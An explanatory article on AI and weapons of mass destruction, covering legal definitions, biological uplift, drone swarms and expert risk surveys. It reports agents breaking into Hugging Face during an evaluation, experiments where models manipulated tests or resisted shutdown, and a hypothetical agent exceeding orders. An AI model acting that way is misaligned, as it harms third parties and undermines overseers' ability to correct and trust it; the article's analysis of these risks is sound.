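# AI as a weapon of mass destruction and AI as an adversary

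## What counts as a weapon of mass destruction, and how AI came into it

A weapon of mass destruction (WMD) is a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon. Artificial intelligence (AI) came into the subject because people might use an AI system to help them make a chemical or biological weapon, or an AI system might itself act against people, with no human attacker behind it. AI developers, biologists and governments disagree about how likely either is. Some of the confusion comes from the term WMD, which has a much wider meaning in American criminal law than at the United Nations and, since December 2025, a still wider one in American drug policy.

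### The legal definitions

The international definition dates from 1948, when the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments had to say which weapons it would not cover. *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 1990) quotes the commission's list: "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons". The commission also included "any weapons developed in the future which have characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the other weapons on the list.

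Under that last clause, only a future weapon's effect matters, not how it works, so software could in principle qualify if it killed on the scale of an atomic bomb. If an AI system only helped someone make a known nerve agent or germ, the clause wouldn't be needed, because the agent is already on the list.

Governments have repeatedly reaffirmed the clause but found little to apply it to. In a 2017 resolution, the UN General Assembly said it was determined to prevent new weapons of mass destruction from emerging, and member states vote on the text at intervals. The United States broke the consensus in 2005. In 2008 it cast the only vote against, with 175 states in favour, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. US delegates argued that no new weapon of mass destruction had appeared since 1948 and that states should attend to the existing ones. The latest vote took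 place in autumn 2026 in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. *177 стран ООН поддержали резолюцию о запрете нового оружия массового уничтожения* (2026), published by Life.ru, a Russian outlet with state funding, reports 177 votes in favour, citing the foreign ministry of Belarus, which proposed the resolution.

American criminal law defines the term far more broadly. Section 2332a of the U.S. Code's title on crimes and criminal procedure makes it a federal crime to use a weapon of mass destruction, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment, or death if anyone dies. The term covers any "destructive device"; any weapon meant to kill or seriously injure through toxic chemicals; any weapon involving a biological agent, a toxin or a vector that carries one; and any weapon designed to release radiation at a level dangerous to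 human life. The first item broadens the definition most. Section 921 of the same title, in Justia's copy, counts explosive, incendiary and gas bombs as destructive devices, along with grenades and larger rockets. The statute sets no minimum number of people a weapon must be able to kill, so a person who throws a hand grenade in an American street can face a WMD charge.

On 15 December 2025 President Trump extended the label further, with an executive order that classed illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and its core precursor chemicals as weapons of mass destruction. The order, *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (Federal Register, 2025), describes the drug as "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic". It cites overdose deaths, cartel violence and the possibility that organised adversaries could use fentanyl in a large-scale terror attack. Only the terror attack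 resembles anything the commission had in mind in 1948. The deaths so far come from the drug trade, and Trump overstated their number at the signing, giving a figure of two to three hundred thousand a year that Michigan Public's *Trump designates street fentanyl as WMD, escalating militarization of drug war* (2025) described as wildly inflated.

The order directs prosecutors to seek heavier sentences, tells the Department of Homeland Security to use its WMD intelligence against smuggling networks, and has officials consider whether the armed forces should help. It does not change the wording of section 2332a. The first Trump administration had considered the same step but dropped it after internal resistance, according to *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?*, a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank. The commentary warns that if governments begin to class one potent drug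 after another as a WMD, they may weaken controls on the nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons the label was meant for.

"Weapon of mass destruction" can mean a grenade or a street drug, so readers can infer little about scale from the term alone. People who argue about AI mostly use it in its older, narrower sense, and AI companies often write "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) instead.

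### Chemical and biological weapons compared

Within that narrower list, the AI debate concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, especially germs that could cause a pandemic, because the harm they do grows as they spread.

A chemical weapon poisons the people who come into contact with it. However toxic the substance, an attacker has to make and release enough of it to reach every victim, and the damage stays more or less where the release happened. The same limits apply to biological weapons that use a toxin or a germ that does not spread from person to person. With a contagious agent, the attacker only has to cause the first cases, because those victims infect others.

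Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people each case infects. Starting from a single case, the nth round of infection contains R to the power n new cases. If R is 2, the tenth round has 1,024 new cases and the twentieth has more than a million, with no further effort by anyone. Real outbreaks fall short of this because people become immune, avoid each other or get treatment, and once R drops below 1 the outbreak shrinks. A poison doesn't spread from person to person, so an attacker needs roughly twice as much to harm twice as many people.

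Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, explains why it concentrates on biology in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.) Its first reason is that a virus could spread far beyond its first target, in a way that is "qualitatively different from weapons with more local effects". *Misuse Risks*, a chapter of a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, makes the same contrast. It also cites an estimate that a vaccine could cost some ten thousand times as much to develop as the virus it protects against.

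The uncontrolled spread that makes a pandemic agent so destructive also makes it impossible to aim, and so a poor weapon for most purposes. CeSIA notes that such agents may be strategically useless to states because they are slow and indiscriminate, which leaves terrorists as the main worry. Rankings that put pandemic agents at the top therefore mostly reflect the size of the worst case. Anthropic places the subject among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and says that its staff disagree about the magnitude of the risk. A small probability multiplied by millions of deaths can still outweigh a likelier attack that kills dozens, which is roughly why every safety framework that a leading AI developer had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. Much of the disagreement is over the probability, which is very hard to measure.

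### The AI systems and the vocabulary

Most of the argument concerns language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. A language model becomes an agent when somebody gives it tools, such as a web browser or the means to run code, and lets it carry out a task over many steps. Developers rarely build these systems specifically for biology, but Anthropic explains that the models learn it anyway because their training text includes scientific papers, books and online discussions.

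Biological AI tools are narrower than language models. They learn from biological data, and scientists use them for tasks such as predicting a protein's shape or designing a new protein. AlphaFold is the best known. *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025), from BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, argues that language models make it easier for novices to build a biological weapon, while biological tools extend what anyone is able to build. The two dangers call for different tests, and CSIS, another Washington think tank, recommends in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that the US government evaluate biological design tools in their own right, including those with no company behind them.

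Some models of both kinds are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), run the model on their own machines and alter it. A developer can watch for abuse and cut users off if it offers a model only through its own website, but it can't do this for copies that people run themselves.

This is hard to police because biology includes a lot of dual-use research, legitimate work whose results could also help someone make a weapon. Studying how a virus infects cells, for example, helps people develop vaccines but could also help someone make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic describes AI as a whole as dual-use because the abilities that make a model useful to biologists are the ones the company fears someone will abuse. Refusing every question about dangerous germs would leave many doctors and researchers without help they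 need.

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for their own harmful purpose. The system may work exactly as its makers intended, but for a user they did not intend. Misalignment is a fault in the system itself, which pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Loss of control would mean that people could no longer correct or stop a system that was acting against their interests. CeSIA separates misuse and misalignment to make them easier to explain, but expects a mixture of the two in the future.

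The key measure for misuse is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with other resources, such as the internet alone. Dangerous information from a chatbot provides no uplift if an ordinary web search would have turned it up too, so an alarming answer is not enough to establish uplift. Marginal risk applies the same reasoning to a whole model. It is the risk that releasing the model adds to a world that already has other models and public libraries. Uplift also depends on how much of the work a person can learn from text. Laboratory scientists rely on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that comes from doing the work and is hard to write down. Anthropic's example is recognising by eye when a reaction has reached the right point.

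### From the first demonstrations to the present

In 2022, researchers took a model built for drug discovery, set it to look for toxic compounds instead, and in under six hours had about 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, some of them apparently deadlier than known chemical weapons. The result is still widely quoted. CeSIA recounts it, and it was in the headline of MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), the Japanese version of an article by the journalist Jessica Hamzelou. The model only proposed molecules, and somebody would still have had to make them. But the researchers did show that a tool for finding medicines could easily be used to find toxic compounds, which is a clear example of dual use.

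In 2023 the worry moved from specialised tools to chatbots. CeSIA reports that in a classroom exercise, students with no background in biology used chatbots to find the names of several potential pandemic agents, and information about how people produce them, within an hour. This is weak evidence of uplift, because it doesn't show what the same students would have found in an hour with a search engine, or that they could have handled a virus. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology compared language models with the internet in 2024 and concluded that they did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond existing sources of information.

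Other reviewers agreed at the time. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a December 2024 literature review by a team from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and several AI companies, which found no immediate risk from current language models or biological tools. Four months later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, judged that its models were approaching the level it calls high risk. In 2025 Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4, then its newest model, would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to develop such weapons, so it switched on stronger safeguards as a precaution. Both companies had lost confidence in an earlier reassurance, but neither announced that its models had enabled a weapon.

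As far as public reporting shows, nobody has attributed a mass-casualty attack to help from AI. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the warnings "rest on limited evidence and theoretical problems". There is some sign of interest. MIT Technology Review reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that users have asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens, though many of them were probably curious or doing research. The public record is also incomplete, because governments know things about the plans of hostile groups that companies and researchers do not.

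In an essay quoted by Transformer, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a powerful model in effect rents out intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people", some of whom would kill millions if they had an easy way to do it. MIT Technology Review reports that many scientists think present measures against biological weapons are sufficient. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier of AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. That month Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all of humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Amodei's warning was about people using AI to kill, while Hubinger's estimate leaves open whether any human would be directing the AI.

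## AI as a tool, as a weapon and as an adversary

The cases that people lump together as AI risk can be sorted by who wants the harm, who carries out the act, and what physically does the damage.

AI is a tool when it helps a person who intends harm, but something else injures the victims. Terrorists who ask a chatbot for help with a nerve agent are using AI as a tool, much as they might use a textbook or a hired chemist. AI is a weapon when a person intends harm and an AI-run system inflicts it, as when a commander launches armed drones that find and strike people without further orders. AI is an adversary when the harm comes from the system's own aims or conduct, with no human attacker.

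A machine can have an aim in this sense without being conscious or hating anyone. Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, points out that roboticists use "autonomy" to mean only purposeful behaviour, such as a torpedo seeking its target. A misaligned system can therefore be an adversary whether or not it has any inner experience.

Other writers divide the subject in similar ways. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems as separate threats to national security. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists, advises policymakers in *Converging Risks* (2026) to ask whether a proposal treats humans, AI systems or a combination of the two as the actor. It attributes much of the disagreement over AI to this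 question. People who think AI is overhyped regard humans as the only real actors, so they see worries about controlling AI as exaggerated. People who expect AI systems to become powerful actors think plans aimed only at human misuse leave out the main danger.

### Hard cases

| Case | Who wants the harm | Who carries out the act | What does the damage | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scientist asks a chatbot for help | The scientist, or nobody | The scientist | A chemical or biological weapon, if anything | Tool |
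| Armed drone swarm | A commander or terrorist | The swarm | The drones' bombs or bullets | Weapon |
| Mistaken AI advice in nuclear command | Nobody wants a war over a mistake | Leaders and officers | Nuclear warheads | None: an accident |
| An agent breaks into a third party's system | Nobody who gave it orders | The agent | The agent's own commands | Between tool and adversary |
| A misaligned system uses a biological weapon | The system | The system, or people working for it | A germ or toxin | Adversary |

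Even the scientist's case is difficult, because so much biology is dual-use that a developer who sees only the question can't tell a vaccine researcher from a poisoner. The system may also influence what the person wants. The Federation of American Scientists argues that people who work with AI still make the choices, but that the AI affects which options look feasible, urgent or justified. If a chatbot talked a resentful chemist into an attack the chemist had never considered, some of the harmful aim would have come from the chatbot, and "tool" would no longer describe it adequately.

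The nuclear case is an accident, so it doesn't fit any of these categories. Suppose an AI system that advises nuclear commanders mistakes something harmless for incoming missiles, and a president who trusts it orders a launch. The case resembles tool use because people fire the missiles, but the president is trying to defend the country. Like a smoke alarm that goes off by mistake, the system sets events in motion but isn't an adversary, because it has no aim against anybody.

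Such errors can happen without AI. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile launch, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The Federation of American Scientists worries that AI could make it harder for an officer in Petrov's position to make that judgment, because a machine-written assessment can look objective when its assumptions are wrong, and faster systems leave less time to check. The federation draws on "normal accident theory", which predicts accidents in any system whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and whose failures spread faster than operators can diagnose them.

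Small changes would move the nuclear case into another category. If a government meant to attack and let an AI system choose the targets and fire at them, the combined system would be a weapon. If the AI slanted its warnings to bring about a launch, it would be an adversary. A slanted warning and a mistaken one could look the same to the president. To tell them apart, investigators would need to know how the system behaved on many other occasions.

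An agent that breaks into someone else's computers while pursuing an assigned goal is hard to classify, because a person sets the goal, which may be harmless, and the agent picks the harmful means. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Such conduct fits the definition of an adversary, though the word suggests a lasting hostility that a single break-in doesn't establish. A user who tells an agent to get some data by any means necessary has been reckless, while a user who orders the break-in has turned the agent into a weapon against computers.

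A misaligned AI that used a biological weapon would be an adversary, but the germ would be the weapon of mass destruction. If the AI needed people to do the physical work and they didn't know what the work was for, it would be using them as tools. Whether a person or an AI intended the attack would make little difference to the victims or to anyone trying to contain the outbreak.

### Armed drone swarms

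Drone swarms are the strongest candidate for a weapon of mass destruction (WMD) that is itself an AI system. The most careful case for this is Kallenborn's *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study for the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies. In a true swarm the drones communicate and adjust to one another, so drones that people steer separately don't count. Kallenborn applies the WMD label only to armed swarms that move and choose targets by themselves.

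Kallenborn compares these swarms with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in three respects. The first is the degree of harm. Ten thousand drones with large bombs and missiles would pass almost any threshold for mass casualties, although Kallenborn grants that swarms are less lethal than the traditional weapons. The second is morality, because a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians will kill both. Software would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake, often in rain or shadow, and then determine whether the person holding the rifle is a farmer, or a soldier too badly wounded to fight. The third is the method of action, in which swarms differ from the traditional weapons. Bombs and bullets kill in ordinary ways, whereas disease, poison and radiation call for special defences such as vaccines and respirators. Kallenborn considers the first two similarities enough to classify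 swarms as weapons of mass destruction.

In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Viveros Álvarez (2024), a Mexican lawyer who sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, goes further and argues that any swarm of thousands of drones would be indiscriminate because no operator could keep track of it. One drone that mistook a school bus for a target could pass the error to all the others. Viveros Álvarez also notes that a few drones carrying a chemical or biological agent would only be vehicles for a WMD. In that case the AI is close to a tool again, because the agent they carry does the killing.

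The moral argument is weakened by its reliance on the limits of machine recognition, which Kallenborn accepts future technology may reduce. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom the study cites, thinks robots could one day distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people do. But a swarm that recognised its targets perfectly might be more frightening. In *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released in 2017, tiny drones hunt down politically active students whom they identify from social media. A government that wanted to wipe out a political movement would value drones that discriminate this well. The better argument is about scale. Russell explained that such weapons become WMD "because you can launch as many as you want".

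Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, rejected the film's scenario in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He disputed four assumptions, quoted in Mind Matters (2018): that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as WMD, that no effective defence exists, that governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. Scharre said these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Kallenborn partly agrees about defences, suggesting that states might just hang nets everywhere if such drones became common.

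These are good reasons to doubt that a massacre by drone swarm is close, but they don't settle whether a swarm is a weapon of mass destruction. Defences also exist against nerve gas and anthrax, which still count as such weapons. Some of the reasons for doubt have also weakened. According to Weber, a Ukrainian company announced in 2023 that its autonomous drones were in use, and a 2026 essay, *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, argues that few barriers remain to mass deployment against civilians.

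Governments still treat autonomous weapons as conventional weapons, which the UN commission distinguished from weapons of mass destruction in 1948, and discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, kept the convention's 128 parties from opening treaty negotiations. The parties gave a group of experts two more years to draft a text and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

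Any agreement would be hard to verify. In a shorter version of the argument, written for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn observes that full autonomy "exists primarily in code". An inspector examining a drone might not be able to tell whether a human would choose its targets, and a software update could change the answer overnight.

A swarm of this kind would be a weapon, not an adversary, however destructive it became. Weber stresses that the drones in *Slaughterbots* follow criteria that people gave them and can't set their own goals. Weber also quotes Russell and three co-authors, who complained that defence officials had dismissed the danger because they didn't believe in Skynet, the computer system that turns against humanity in the *Terminator* films. Russell and his co-authors called that prospect "completely unconnected to the risk of humans using autonomous weapons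 as WMDs". They were right that people could use these weapons for mass destruction without a machine rebelling, but "completely" is too strong, because a misaligned system could do far more damage with access to an armed swarm than without it.

### Whether AI itself is a weapon of mass destruction

Some descriptions of AI suggest that it belongs under the 1948 definition's clause on future weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think nuclear, chemical and biological technologies are a better comparison for AI than electricity or the printing press, because AI too will be central to national power and could cause mass destruction. They also imagine an AI-enabled cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure.

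Software can do physical damage, as the computer worm Stuxnet did when it wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Some official definitions of weapons of mass destruction would also cover software. Kallenborn cites a review by the WMD scholar Seth Carus that found twenty definitions in use within the US government. The broadest group covers weapons of mass "effect", potentially including cyberattacks.

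However, the UN definition covers weapons, and developers don't build general-purpose language models to hurt people. Kallenborn objects that definitions based only on effect would include the airliners that hijackers flew into buildings on 11 September 2001, and every chemical plant whose gases could kill a town's residents if someone attacked it. A language model resembles the chemical plant because people built it for another purpose but it could contribute to a disaster. The model would also need something else, such as a germ, a drone or a power grid, to kill anyone.

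Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as "not merely a new weapon" but a way to speed up all military innovation. That makes it more like an entire arms industry than a bomb. "Weapon" would also be the wrong word for an AI that became an adversary, because nobody would be wielding it.

So a language model doesn't meet the definition, but a purpose-built system might, such as an autonomous swarm or a cyberweapon that killed on the scale of the listed weapons. That comparison is inexact because the listed weapons differ so much. Kallenborn points out that an assassin used ricin, a toxin, to kill one man, the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov. If killing one person is the standard, a handgun is also comparable to a listed weapon.

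Labelling a swarm a WMD would have some legal effect. The Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty prohibit states from placing WMD on the ocean floor or on celestial bodies. Neither treaty defines the term, so both would cover a swarm that counted as one. Viveros Álvarez hopes the stigma alone would deter governments. The effect on public opinion is less certain. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll that Kallenborn cites, 17 per cent of Americans thought their country should get involved militarily in Syria, but 63 per cent supported military involvement if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. The question named chemical weapons, though, so people were responding to the weapon rather than to the term "WMD".

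According to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, critics say the term "weapon of mass destruction" frightened the public more than the facts warranted before the Iraq war, because it grouped Iraq's supposed chemical and biological weapons with far more dangerous nuclear weapons. The site also argues for keeping the term because it affects how governments treat swarms and other new weapons. That is a reasonable case for applying it to a specific armed system, but applying it to AI in general would put harmless tools such as homework assistants in the same category as nuclear weapons.

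### Evidence, safeguards and responsibility

The Federation of American Scientists uses a rule of thumb from security analysis in which threat equals intent multiplied by capability, so there is no threat if either is zero. When AI is a tool, the intent is human, and police and intelligence services should look for it. AI researchers can study capability by measuring uplift. When AI is a weapon, engineers need to know whether it hits its intended targets and whether its operators can stop it, and military lawyers have to review it before an army uses it.

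When AI might be an adversary, researchers have to study the system's own tendencies as well as its abilities, and the evidence is harder to interpret. The federation describes controlled experiments in which models with broad goals manipulated their tests or resisted shutdown. Critics reply that many of these settings were artificial and that some encouraged the behaviour. An experiment can prove that a model is able to do something without showing that it would do so unprompted in ordinary use. Researchers also need separate tests for misuse and for disobedience. A trial in which beginners learned nothing dangerous from a chatbot wouldn't show whether an agent will ignore its instructions, and an agent that always follows instructions might still be very good at teaching someone to poison people.

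Safeguards against AI as a weapon can conflict with safeguards against AI as an adversary. A model that always did what its user wanted would never be an adversary to that user, but it would help a murderer as readily as a doctor. Developers therefore train models to refuse some requests. This protects the public, but it also makes everyone depend on the model's judgement about when to refuse, and a model with bad judgement could refuse the wrong people. A chatbot's refusals also do nothing when no human is making the request. Some other measures work against both dangers. Controls on dangerous biological materials, for example, would obstruct a misaligned system as well as a terrorist.

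Responsibility is clearest when AI is a tool, because the attacker intended the harm and a court can punish them. The developer may share the blame if it ignored a known danger. Viveros Álvarez describes an "accountability gap" with autonomous weapons, because a court can't hold a machine liable and no human chose the particular person it killed. A commander still decided to launch the weapon, though, and a court can start with that decision. When AI is an adversary, there may be no such decision. Nobody wanted the harm, and the victims would have to argue that a developer or operator was careless in building or releasing the system.

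### Whether the distinction survives more capable agents

The distinction between tool, weapon and adversary becomes less clear as AI agents do more of the work. Someone who uses a chatbot as a reference book does nearly everything themselves, but someone who gives an agent one sentence of instructions may leave it to plan, buy what it needs and deal with other people. It seems odd to call the agent a tool when it has done almost the whole job. The Federation of American Scientists expects the boundary between threats and vulnerabilities to blur as well. Analysts normally separate a threat, such as an attacker, from a vulnerability, such as a weak lock. Poor oversight of a powerful AI system is a vulnerability, but it could let the system itself become the threat.

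The objection is right that how much of the act the human or the AI carries out is a matter of degree, but the source of the aim doesn't shift in the same way. Courts treat someone who hires a killer as a murderer, even though that person does very little of the work. If the police arrest the would-be attacker before any instruction reaches an AI that is a tool or a weapon, the attack never happens, however capable the AI is. When the AI is an adversary, there is no human attacker to arrest, so ordinary police work remains useful against misuse but offers little against misalignment.

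The reply is weaker once an attack has begun. A person might release a destructive agent and then be unable to recall it. That person would be responsible for the attack, but arresting them wouldn't stop the agent, and defenders would need the same methods they would use against a system that had gone wrong by itself. An agent might also exceed a criminal's orders, for example by shutting down a hospital when it was told only to steal money. The criminal would be guilty of the theft, but the agent would have chosen the worse harm, so neither misuse nor misalignment would fully explain what happened.

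## The case that AI puts mass-casualty weapons within more people's reach

The main worry about AI as a tool is that it could let many people attempt attacks that previously only a few experts could. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this case most fully. A few people want to kill on a vast scale, and what stops them is partly a lack of expertise. AI supplies that expertise cheaply and patiently to almost anyone, so the chance of an attack rises even if each user is extremely unlikely to attempt one.

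### The argument step by step

A few people want to kill strangers in large numbers. Amodei's examples include Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years while sending bombs, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. He also cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

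None of them used a contagious germ, and Amodei thinks this is because none of them could. Aum Shinrikyo had a member with training in virology and tried to produce anthrax and Ebola, but failed. Amodei suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a "disturbed loner" has the motive without the skill. Many terrorists are in fact well educated. Amodei's answer is that difficult attacks select for ability, so the people who succeed at them will be able even if ability and motive are negatively correlated overall. That explains who carries out sophisticated attacks better than it explains why educated people plant simple bombs. But the argument holds even without the correlation, as long as some motivated people lack the skill.

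Amodei fears that "a genius in everyone's pocket" could make up the shortfall. He compares the help to technical support, in which a model guides an ordinary person through a long process and corrects mistakes over weeks or months, which a library can't do. In 2023 sceptics replied that all the information a model could provide was already on Google. Amodei says this was never true of practical know-how, and that the sceptics then argued instead that models couldn't help with the whole process. By mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. OpenAI warned that year that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. There is a separate dispute over whether a model can teach skills that people normally learn through hands-on practice.

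Biosecurity specialists share Amodei's concern, though not always in the same form. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, warned Congress in his 2023 testimony, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, that AI could make it simpler to bring back extinct viruses or create new ones capable of starting a pandemic. In a 2024 interview with The Cipher Brief, *Assessing the dangers of AI and biosecurity*, he said that models would "lower the barriers" but that an attacker with no training at all "isn't my dominant concern today". He was thinking more of states that might put trained scientists to work with these tools. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he wanted the government to review the most powerful models for national security risks. It also reports a survey of more than 100 national security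 experts, 70 per cent of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Those experts saw lower barriers for less skilled people and states as the chief threat.

Many people have access to these models because developers sell them to the general public. Several companies run classifiers, separate models that block dangerous requests and answers, but Amodei concedes that users can get past the restrictions on any model. Some companies have no classifiers, and no rule requires the rest to keep theirs. Amodei worries that firms will drop them to save money once a competitor does. Nobody can enforce such checks on open-weight models.

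If n people are able to carry out an attack and each has an independent chance p of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. While np remains small, this is roughly np, so ten times as many capable people means about ten times the risk, even if each person is no more likely to attack than before.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the AI policy research group GovAI, put estimates into a model of this kind. Righetti considered an AI that enabled an extra 10 per cent of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan. In the model, the number of people capable of an attack rose from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group would cause an epidemic rose from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent.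 Contrary to Amodei's suspicion about motive, Righetti assumed that laboratory biologists with doctorates were several times more likely to attempt an attack than people with less training. The risk still rose about sevenfold, because there are so many people with less training.

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard, is that people who could use AI this way may not want to. A germ may infect the attacker and is hard to aim. It doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and most of them may be incapable of months of careful work. He replies that motives change, that ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers put in a great deal of time and effort, and that a wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". He would still bet that an attack won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. The objection is a good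 reason to think p is tiny for most newly capable people, which makes the expected increase smaller but not zero.

### Attack and defence in biology

Amodei concentrates on biology because he thinks attackers have a built-in advantage there. A contagious agent spreads by itself, whereas defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for enormous numbers of people. Unless they do this very quickly, much of the damage will already be done. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI increases this advantage, because AI help in the laboratory may improve as fast as computing does, while the physical infrastructure of defence can't.

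Defenders can use AI too. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind announced a programme in July to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. It also quotes a former senior US health official who thinks AI and biotechnology give the country a better chance against a pandemic than it had in 2020. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends AI-assisted surveillance, including wastewater monitoring, to shorten the time between the first signs of an outbreak and a coordinated response. Better software could also help companies that sell custom-made DNA recognise dangerous requests, although attackers could use AI to look for gaps in the checks.

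This objection is most convincing for detection, because early warning helps so much against anything that grows exponentially. If each case infects two others and a round of infection takes five days, health officials who spot an outbreak 30 days sooner face one sixty-fourth as many new cases. The objection is weaker for vaccines. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorise it until December, after large trials. An AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved a few days at most.

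Physical work slows attackers as well. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, points out that someone must still be able to carry out the research protocol a model writes. But a single successful attack may start a pandemic, and defenders may then need billions of doses. Amodei accepts that technology could eventually give defenders the advantage and wants AI companies to help, but until then he would rely mainly on prevention. Governments can also put some defences in place before anyone knows which germ is coming, because respirators and equipment that disinfects the air work against many different germs.

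### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

The best-known numbers for the argument come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It reports a survey, conducted between December 2024 and February 2025, of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised their estimates under various assumptions about AI. The table gives the experts' medians. Its last column multiplies each probability by the 100,000-death threshold.

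| Assumption | Yearly risk | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI equals the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

One safeguard was for AI companies to keep their most advanced models' weights private and protect the models against attempts to get round their restrictions. The other was to legally require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts estimated that the two together would remove nearly all the added risk. Neither is fully in place. Anyone can still download capable open-weight models, and Panjabi wrote in October 2026 that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not moved since January. This was despite an open letter, reported by Hart for The Verge, in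 which Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft urged Congress to act.

Most of the experts surveyed expected AI to match the top team on the troubleshooting test, the Virology Capabilities Test, only after 2030. The institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, o3 scored 43.8 per cent, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent, above every expert who had taken the test, according to SecureBio, a biosecurity group that helped create it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54 per cent for OpenAI's June 2026 model. The institute thinks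 AI can probably also do well on long written questions about biological threats, another ability on its list.

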